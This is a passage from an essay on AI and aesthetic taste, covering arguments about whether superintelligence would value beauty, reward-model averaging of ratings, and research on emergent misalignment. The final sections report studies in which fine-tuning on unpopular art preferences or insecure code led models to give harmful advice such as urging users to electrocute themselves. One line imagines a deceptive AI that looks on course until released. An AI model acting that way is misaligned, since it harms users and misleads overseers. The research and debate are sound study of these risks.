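They begin with curiosity. Someone who notices an odd patch of soil may dig there out of curiosity and find buried treasure. A mind without curiosity or any delight in discovery could find it too, by noticing that investigating oddities has often been useful and estimating the value of the information. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the patch hides something worth 500 units, and digging uses resources worth 2 units. On average, digging gains 0.01 × 500 − 2 = 3 units, so the AI digs. If digging used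 10 units, the AI would lose 5 on average, so it would not dig.

The same reasoning seems to apply to mathematical beauty. An AI could record which features of unfinished proofs, such as brevity or symmetry, have tended to precede success. It could then treat symmetry merely as evidence that a proof is likely to work, and pursue symmetrical proofs only as long as symmetry kept predicting success.

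Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not necessarily give itself the feeling of curiosity just because it noticed that the feeling is pleasant. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It could see that a happier version of itself would be glad of the change, but it would decline because that version would use resources on happiness and make fewer cubes. They compare the change to taking a pill that makes people love opening car doors, which hardly anyone would want even though opening car doors is useful.

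Their cheesecake example applies this to novelty. In it, a superintelligence wants as much tasty cheesecake as possible and has a billion galaxies to work with. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it might spend a million years and an entire galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once further improvements were negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that one kind until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't consider that a defect.

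The search for a better cheesecake recipe eventually stops being worthwhile. Suppose an untried recipe is on average 1 unit less tasty than the best one so far, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 0.01 units better. Trying it loses an average of 1 unit on that cheesecake and gains an average of 0.00001 units on each later one, so it is worthwhile only if more than 100,000 cheesecakes remain. With a larger supply the search lasts longer, but the chance of an improvement keeps falling as the good recipes run out, until repeating the best one found is the better choice.

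This is a good argument that intelligence does not require a love of beauty or novelty, but weaker evidence about what real AI systems will be like. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that AI systems may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. They imagine an AI that cares about a strange kind of symmetry and about code that uses memory elegantly, because training once rewarded something similar. Many people would call those tastes, though Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's tastes would resemble ours.

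They also suggest that an AI with a basic drive of curiosity might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. Their cube example counts against this, because an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have the same reason to keep that value as the AI in that example has to keep wanting cubes. An AI would give up its curiosity only if it had the drive without endorsing it.

### How much would a small difference matter?

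The cheesecake argument updates an older one. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) claimed that a future not shaped by values inherited in detail from humans would contain "almost nothing of worth". Yudkowsky welcomed a future of strange beings with pleasures he could not imagine. But he thought it would come about only if something worked to bring it about, and that leaving out a single human value could be enough to prevent it.

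Yudkowsky gave three examples. A mind that never got bored might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that valued feelings but not what those feelings were about might enjoy the feeling of discovery without discovering anything. A mind that did not value experience might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, although he said he was not sure this was possible.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith considers how far the argument extends. He notes, as the researcher Katja Grace has, that these omissions are rather particular, and that they do not show that every small change ruins everything. The more general argument is that two similar goals can lead to similar results in ordinary situations but different results when a powerful agent pursues one of them to an extreme. But if that holds for any difference in goals, it also holds for differences between people.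 Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe that repeats the best experience for ever, while Yudkowsky considers such a universe worthless.

In Leder's study, about three quarters of the women's taste in abstract art was private, meaning not shared with the others. Still, if one of those students filled a universe with her favourite paintings, it is hard to believe that it would be nearly worthless to another student. The second student might find many of the pictures dull, but she would surely prefer them to an endless supply of paperclips. Carlsmith likewise thinks that a great many people with such power would do much better than paperclips. So some differences in taste take away little value, and it is an open question whether an AI's differences would be like that.

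### Useful exploration and inherited taste

Critics of *Value is Fragile* have often replied that boredom is not unique to humans. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to explore, since an agent that repeats itself may be stuck with a poor method. In *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?*, a forum discussion of what AI might do after human extinction, one participant suggests that human values may be more generic than they look and partly grow out of drives such as curiosity.

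The cheesecake example is only a partial answer, because it assumes that the best recipe stays the best. In a world with rivals, changing conditions or a goal that no agent can ever finish, exploration might always remain useful. Even then, the AI would explore only because it was useful. A civilisation of such AIs might produce things that people would have admired, such as giant structures around stars, without any of its members admiring them. Another participant in the discussion suspects that ruthlessly efficient engineering would be dull even to look at.

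The other reply is more relevant to the systems that companies are building. Language models learn from an enormous record of human culture, and they seem to have picked up some human tastes, including a liking for polished popular prose and for the names that recent parents like. They might keep these tastes as they become more advanced.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that training on human data makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking. But in the supplement page *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier …*, they argue that the gain is small. They compare it to hoping that monkeys at typewriters will produce just the first act of *Hamlet* rather than all of Shakespeare, which is astronomically more likely but still hopeless. *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* adds that predicting many different people takes different machinery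 from being one of them.

That distinction is sound, and it also separates forecasting a taste from having one. But the monkeys are a poor comparison because they type at random, whereas developers repeatedly select models for producing what people like. Models already choose contemplative subjects when nobody directs them, so training does more than teach them to forecast. Nobody knows whether such preferences would survive if a system became much more capable and began to revise its own goals. One participant in the forum discussion compares this to a Mars mission, in which a small mistake can produce a near miss because the engineers aimed at Mars. Another answers that a deceptive AI might only appear to be on course until people release it.

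### Would an AI that loved beauty keep people?

Even if a superintelligence did value beauty, people might not benefit. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement, describes Schmidhuber's view that an AI with a preference for simplicity would love human beings because they are good at simplifying things. Yudkowsky and Soares test this reasoning on an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical and people make a lot of car wheels, but the AI could arrange the same atoms far more symmetrically. If it cared about some special symmetry that only human bodies have, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources. Similarly, farmers who wanted eggs did not give chickens pleasant lives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that all this applies equally to an AI that values beauty.

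The argument assumes that valuing something means wanting as much of it as possible. But people who love the Alhambra usually want that particular building to survive, and to see it again, without asking whether its stone would make two better palaces. An AI that appreciated particular things in this way might preserve people, or at least forests and cities, even if it could design something more beautiful. Preserving people would not ensure that they lived well, however. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* describes a hypothetical AI that values its history and keeps a record of where everyone's atoms used to be. For people to flourish, the AI would have to care about their welfare, which does not follow from loving beauty.

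### What a future without people would be worth

Suppose that humanity dies out and its machines fill a distant solar system with lattices of coloured ice that humans would have found beautiful. The machines might break down, leaving the lattices drifting in a universe without minds. They might instead keep building, ranking the designs and melting the worst without feeling anything, or they might enjoy what they make.

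| | Beauty is mind-independent | Beauty is what would please suitable human judges | Beauty is what pleases the judges who exist at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattices and no minds | Can be beautiful | Beautiful | Not beautiful, as there are no judges |
| Machines that rank but feel nothing | Can be beautiful, and the rankings may be correct | Beautiful, and the rankings are correct if they match those judges' responses | Not beautiful, as nobody feels pleasure |
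| Machines that enjoy the lattices | Can be beautiful, whatever the machines feel | Beautiful, whatever the machines feel | Beautiful, if the machines count as suitable judges |

Only the last column makes the beauty of the ice depend on who has survived. A response-dependence theorist who always takes human beings as the judges can agree with the realist that the drifting lattices are beautiful, just as both can call a photograph in a locked drawer beautiful. They would disagree if the machines built things that every suitable human judge would find hideous. The realist could say that the machines may have discovered a beauty that people cannot see. The response-dependence theorist would have to call the things ugly or accept the machines as judges with their own standard.

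Even if the lattices are beautiful, it may not be good that they exist. Moore at first thought that unseen beauty had some value, but soon came to think it had almost none. Yudkowsky goes at least as far, writing that a universe without a witness "might as well not be". A realist who agrees with them can still care what the machines enjoy, because Moore also thought that admiring something is worth more if it really is beautiful, and that admiring ugly things is an evil.

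A hedonist would judge these cases differently. If only pleasure is good, the drifting lattices and those ranked by unfeeling machines are equally worthless, however beautiful they are. An aesthetic hedonist need not believe that only pleasure is good, but would reach much the same conclusion about the ice, because its value would lie wholly in pleasing people and nobody is left to please. There is value only once there are machines that enjoy their work. But a strict hedonist would think it just as good if those machines got equal pleasure from a single test tone, or from an illusion with no lattices behind it. Anyone who feels that something would be missing from that future must value something besides pleasure, such as variety, contact with real things, or the beauty of what the machines enjoy.

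Someone who is not a hedonist could also find some worth in the machines that feel nothing. The machines solve design problems, and their lattices might have artistic merit as well as beauty because, unlike a canyon, they were made. This could make the ranking machines much better than the drifting ice, depending on how much an achievement matters if no one cares about it.

In the forum discussion, one participant asks why people should care whether anything interesting happens after they are gone. The reply is that beings like us in some respects might carry our values forward, and that a happy civilisation of machines would be better than an empty universe. This reply depends on the machines having feelings, but observers might be unable to tell whether they do, since machines that feel nothing might build the same lattices and give the same reasons for their rankings.

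## Whose taste AI systems should be given

Companies already give AI systems a taste of sorts when they train image generators to make pictures that people rate highly. Deciding whose ratings to use, and how closely a system should follow them, is part of alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. Most writing on alignment concerns moral values. In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Helliwell (2024) argues that the alignment problem also covers aesthetic values, but that people should not want AI to be fully aligned with them.

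### The case for some misalignment

Helliwell starts from the usual statement of the alignment problem, that AI should share human values. People value beauty, so a system whose taste differed from everyone's would be misaligned even if it harmed nobody. Research on computer vision suggests how such a difference could arise. Some networks rely more on texture than on shape when they sort images, while people do the reverse. In an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#14 Alice Helliwell*, she imagines a system that infers from people's love of landscape paintings that they love green.

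Helliwell does not think every difference of this kind would be a loss. Few people liked Van Gogh's paintings when he made them, and a machine that gave his contemporaries exactly what they already liked would not have produced anything like them. She compares such a machine to a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. She therefore defends the philosopher Martin Peterson's "moderate" position that AI should align with some human values but need not match every human preference. She still wants alignment where taste has moral consequences.

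Helliwell's example of a value that AI may already have added is weirdness. Image generators used to draw hands with extra fingers and put noses in the wrong place. Many people found this funny, and some artists pushed the systems to do more of it. She thinks it appeals to people partly because no human painter would fail in that way. In a thesis, Vlaad (2026) similarly argues that artists can exploit the biases of AI systems to give their work an aesthetic feature that Vlaad calls misalignment.

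In both cases, though, people did the choosing. The generator produced six fingers by mistake, and an artist saw that it was worth keeping. This is good evidence that a machine's errors can be useful to someone with taste, but it doesn't show that the machine's own taste was worth following. Helliwell also describes a system with a different threshold for boredom, which repeatedly paints almost the same picture and treats each one as new. That system is misaligned too, and it is hard to imagine anyone learning to love its work.

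Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, a book chapter on aesthetic alignment, describes two ways of using an image generator. Sometimes the user has a picture in mind and describes it, as a witness describes a face to a police artist. At other times the user has only a phrase and lets the generator fill in the rest. Arielli compares the second case to hiring an architect. Clients rarely know exactly what they want, and the architect has enough authority in matters of taste to suggest things they would not have thought of.

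The distinction helps to show when Helliwell's freedom is appropriate. Someone who asks for a grey marsh is let down by a golden one, but a request for "a landscape" leaves most of the decisions to the system, and the person asking might be glad if it sometimes decided differently from everyone else.

### Who could tell that a strange taste was better?

Van Gogh is a comforting example because everyone knows his work came to be admired. Many other painters offended the public and were simply bad, and hardly anyone remembers them. If only one in a hundred offensive works is great, a system that offended people at random would produce 99 failures for every success. Anyone arguing for misalignment therefore needs a way to recognise the successes, and what counts as a success depends on what beauty is.

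Suppose beauty is what would please practised and unprejudiced human judges. A machine's unfamiliar taste is then an improvement if such judges would come to enjoy its choices more. People could test this by living with the pictures it chooses for some months. They would need other unfamiliar pictures for comparison, as in the experiment with Millais and Kinkade, because repetition alone can make people like something more.

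But if the machine passed, it would be odd to call its taste misaligned, because it would match the taste people would have after practice and differ only from the taste they have now. One of the podcast's hosts raised a similar objection with Helliwell, suggesting that innovative art may only broaden people's understanding of values they already hold. She answered that a system could not get at such values if people were not yet aware of them. That is a fair point about training, since ratings record what people like today, but it supports looking for a better target than today's ratings rather than deliberately misaligning the system.

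If beauty is mind-independent, an AI system could be right about what is beautiful even if no human ever agreed with it, but then nobody could check. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines how arguments from the evolutionary origins of human values bear on alignment. A realist about beauty who accepts such an argument about taste has less reason to train AI on human preferences. But an AI system's taste is also shaped by its training data and its developers' choices, and the realist would need some reason to think that these produce accurate taste more reliably than evolution did.

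A third possibility is that machines can judge beauty by their own standard. Their taste would then be neither better nor worse than ours, but people would have little reason to want pictures that pleased only machines.

Helliwell says she does not know whether aesthetic values are "out there" for someone to discover, but her practical advice does not depend on the answer. People who doubt their own taste have reason to want some work that it would have filtered out, and looking at a strange picture carries little risk. As she says of today's image generators, anyone who dislikes the results can stop using them. The same advice would be much riskier for a system that designed whole neighbourhoods, because residents could not easily avoid the results.

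### What averaging does

In practice, most systems get their taste from people's pooled ratings. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which pictures people will favour, and then adjust the image generator until its pictures score higher. Hu argues in *Machine Neuroaesthetics Is Advancing Computational Creativity* that relying on ratings, engagement figures and learned preferences leaves the judgement opaque and hard to audit.

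It also loses information. Suppose 50 people love bright posters, 50 love bleak scenery, and all of them rate three pictures out of 10.

| Picture | Poster lovers | Bleak scenery lovers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cliffs in sunshine | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Tidal marsh in grey light | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Lake at sunset | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A generator trained on the averages will move towards producing pictures of lakes at sunset, which nobody ranked first. That may be the right choice for a hospital waiting room, where everyone has to look at the same wall and nobody hates the lake. A tool that makes a separate picture for each user could do better by giving each group its favourite, which would raise the average from 7 to 9.

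The result also depends on how developers collect opinions. With 60 poster lovers and 40 lovers of bleak scenery, the lake still has the highest average score, at 7, compared with 6.2 for the cliffs and 4.8 for the marsh, so scoring selects a compromise. But if people only choose between two pictures at a time, the cliffs, which the majority prefers, beat both rivals by 60 votes to 40. The minority doesn't get its favorite under either method.

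The women in Leder's study agreed much less about abstract art than about faces, so an average of people's tastes is a much poorer summary of what they want from an abstract painting than from a portrait.

### Do the tools narrow what people make?

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested what happens when a user deliberately asks for something most people would not find attractive. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to include qualities that raters usually mark down, such as gloom, blur or clashing colours. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. Several reward models judged which of the two pictures better fitted the rewritten caption, and the researchers compared their choices with those of a large vision model that agreed well with human raters.

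HPSv3, a reward model trained on people's preferences, picked the right picture only 38 per cent of the time. BLIP, an older network that matches pictures to text and had no training on preferences, was right 97 per cent of the time, so the captions were not too hard to understand. One caption described a dimly lit street where a red double-decker bus was barely visible, to suggest loneliness. HPSv3 scored the picture made from that caption 11.9 and the picture made from the ordinary caption 14.6.

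Training image generators to raise such scores affects what they produce. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, refined the Flux image generator into DanceFlux, partly to score well on general aesthetics. In about 64 per cent of cases, the picture DanceFlux made from the rewritten caption fitted the request no better than its ordinary picture did. Guo and colleagues also ran about 10,000 real artworks through the reward models and found that the artworks scored significantly lower than AI-generated images. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23 from HPSv3, while polished AI pictures often get between 10 and 15. The artwork scores are weaker evidence than the caption results, because the reward models had learned mainly from photographs and AI images and may be unreliable on paintings.

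Two results, however, indicate that developers can make a generator good at pretty pictures without making it bad at other kinds. Google's Nano Banana made conventionally attractive or unattractive pictures as requested. The Flux version that best followed the unusual requests was one that the company Krea had refined to suit its own team's taste. Guo and colleagues suggest that refining it to a particular taste may have left it more flexible than refining it to a general one would have, or that Krea had started from a less heavily refined version.

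Guo and colleagues conclude that a user's instructions should take priority over general preferences, and that users should be able to turn the aesthetic training down or off. This seems right for users who already have a picture in mind, but it doesn't help someone who types only "a landscape", because some default has to fill in the rest.

All of this concerns what the tools produce, and does not show that people who use them will make or like a narrower range of things. No person was involved in the loop of drawing and describing that ended in grand buildings and pastoral landscapes. People can discard a dull picture, edit it or ask for another. They may also react against the style. Arielli notes that writers have begun to avoid words such as "delve" in case readers suspect a machine, and expects that artists may avoid images that look too smooth. The organiser of an Australian photography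 contest disqualified a real photograph by Suzi Dougherty because it looked too perfect to be real.

If many people respond like this, AI will push human work away from AI's style. That would not necessarily widen the range of human work, since a photographer who is afraid to take a flawless picture has lost an option. These scattered cases can't show which effect is larger. A study would have to follow people who use the tools and similar people who don't, and compare how much each group's work varies.

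### Hiring people with taste

AI developers who dislike the crowd's taste can pay for the judgments of a selected group instead. According to the Greek business site Newmoney, the San Francisco start-up Taste Labs has recruited about 1,000 creative professionals, whom it calls "Tastemakers", to assess work for AI models. The company works with leading AI companies and has 30 full-time employees, $18.5 million of venture capital, and revenue in the tens of millions of dollars.

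The company treats taste as a kind of pattern recognition. It started with product websites, company presentations and brochures, whose designs it breaks down into measurable elements such as typography, colour, movement and proportion. Its first commercial product lets a business write down its brand's aesthetic rules so that AI-generated material will follow them. Only the customer's taste matters for this product, so it is easy to decide whose taste to use.

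Elsewhere, the choice of raters can reverse the result, as it did when general readers preferred machine-written prose and trained readers preferred human writing. Hume would have trusted the trained readers more. But he also wanted critics to be free from prejudice, and a thousand designers who trained in similar schools and follow the same fashions may share many prejudices. Hiring experts also doesn't remove the problem of averaging. If half of them love ornament and half hate it, their average will favour the brochure that both halves find acceptable.

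A system that can detect clashing colours and cramped type will be useful, because they usually make a brochure bad. Reducing design to such elements works less well when a designer is right to break the pattern. Automatic song raters trained on expert opinion had a similar problem and often scored the best songs too low. Taste Labs says it wants tools that respond to the diversity of people's tastes, which would require it to keep its experts' disagreements as well as their scores.

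In *Why We Like Things*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Nguyen (2026) argues that the technology industry's idea of taste is confused. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, calls taste "a new core skill", and investors and founders say it is what people will still contribute once machines do the technical work. They seldom explain what taste is, but in Nguyen's account they treat it as measurable, or at least as something a person can have more or less of, like money. Yet the same people expect AI to write novels and make films, which also take taste.

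The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models already contain judgements of taste, including those in the literary criticism they are trained on and in the scales people use to rate their answers. He thinks executives who call taste the last thing left to humans are expressing anxiety about their own jobs. He is right about the models, so developers can hardly leave an AI without any taste. But this does not settle whether a model that contains other people's judgements can make its own.

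Nguyen compares the present with Britain during the Industrial Revolution, when factories made cheap goods and French products dominated the luxury market. In 1835 the politician William Ewart urged Parliament to spread knowledge of the fine arts and design. The inquiry that followed led to publicly funded design schools and to museums such as the Victoria and Albert in London. People disagreed about how to teach taste, but they agreed that it could be taught and that the nation should be responsible for teaching it.

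The comparison suggests that AI could help its users develop their own taste, as Maya helped Joan to hear the melody in the Beethoven quartet. Taste Labs instead collects judgements from people who have spent years learning to make them, so that its customers need not learn. A system that taught its users might show someone who always picks the sunny cliffs what there is to see in the marsh, then let her decide. Whoever builds such a system still has to choose what it points out. Ewart wanted better taste so that Britain could compete with France, and Bourdieu would have asked whose taste the design schools were teaching.

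### Unpopular taste and harmful answers

Training an AI to have an unusual taste might also change its behavior in unrelated areas. In 2025, researchers found that a language model trained further only on insecure code began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including advice to users to electrocute themselves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies produced the same effect, known as emergent misalignment, with many other kinds of training data.

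One of them used aesthetic taste. Woodruff (2025) had noticed that models with this problem often said they liked unpopular art and music. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a research note posted on LessWrong, tested whether training a model to express unpopular tastes would cause the problem. Woodruff had Claude Sonnet 4 write examples in which a user asks an open question about art, music, architecture or atmosphere and the assistant names something most people dislike. None of the examples mentioned harming anyone.

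After training on unpopular preferences, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9 per cent of the original study's test questions. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Woodruff then trained models on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, and found notably less misalignment. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the assistant stated them mildly or explained them at length. This is good evidence that unpopularity mattered, although Woodruff relied on language models to confirm which preferences were unpopular.

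Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) were misaligned. The effect appears in a third model. But when they gave the same answers to a newer AI judge, the rate rose from 3.7 to 8.0 per cent, so we can't conclude much from the difference between 5.9 and 15.9 per cent.

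Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model learned from its original training which kinds of people say which things. If the examples flout good taste in every answer, the easiest way to produce more like them may be to imitate a contrarian or a cartoon villain, who would also give cruel advice. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) supports part of this, at least for openly harmful training data, by showing that a general tendency to misbehave is more stable and efficient for a model to learn than a narrow one. Another explanation is that any sufficiently odd training weakens the model's earlier safety training.

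Two informal experiments bear on the second explanation. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) trained a small model on 200 harmless and mostly correct answers that all mentioned excrement. The model occasionally gave harmful answers, and did so more often than a model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions. But the excrement examples were also about twice as hard for the model to predict at the start of training, so oddity alone might explain the difference. In *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, another researcher rewrote the answers in mystical language, so that a farmer spreading manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". These examples were even harder to predict, yet they did not produce the same level of misalignment. So oddity alone is probably not enough, and the kind of speaker the examples suggest may matter.

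None of this shows that people with unpopular taste are worse people, or that a machine must be conventional to be safe. Most answers were harmless even after the training. Models also differ greatly in how easily narrow training corrupts them. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 other sets of examples. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, and the two newest models scored lowest. But the most resistant model may have scored low because the training method did not reach enough of its network to change it.

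The experiment complicates Helliwell's proposal. Moderate alignment assumes that developers can let an AI's taste vary without changing its moral values, but in these models the two changed together. A company that wanted to sell an AI critic with severe or eccentric taste would have to check what else about the model had changed.

A reader of Woodruff's post suggested an experiment to help show how serious this is. Researchers could train a model to like funeral doom, a very slow and gloomy kind of heavy metal, with every conversation set in a forum for people who love it. If the model still became harmful, the cause would be the disliked music itself. If it did not, the cause would be contempt for the audience, which an AI could avoid while championing unfashionable art.
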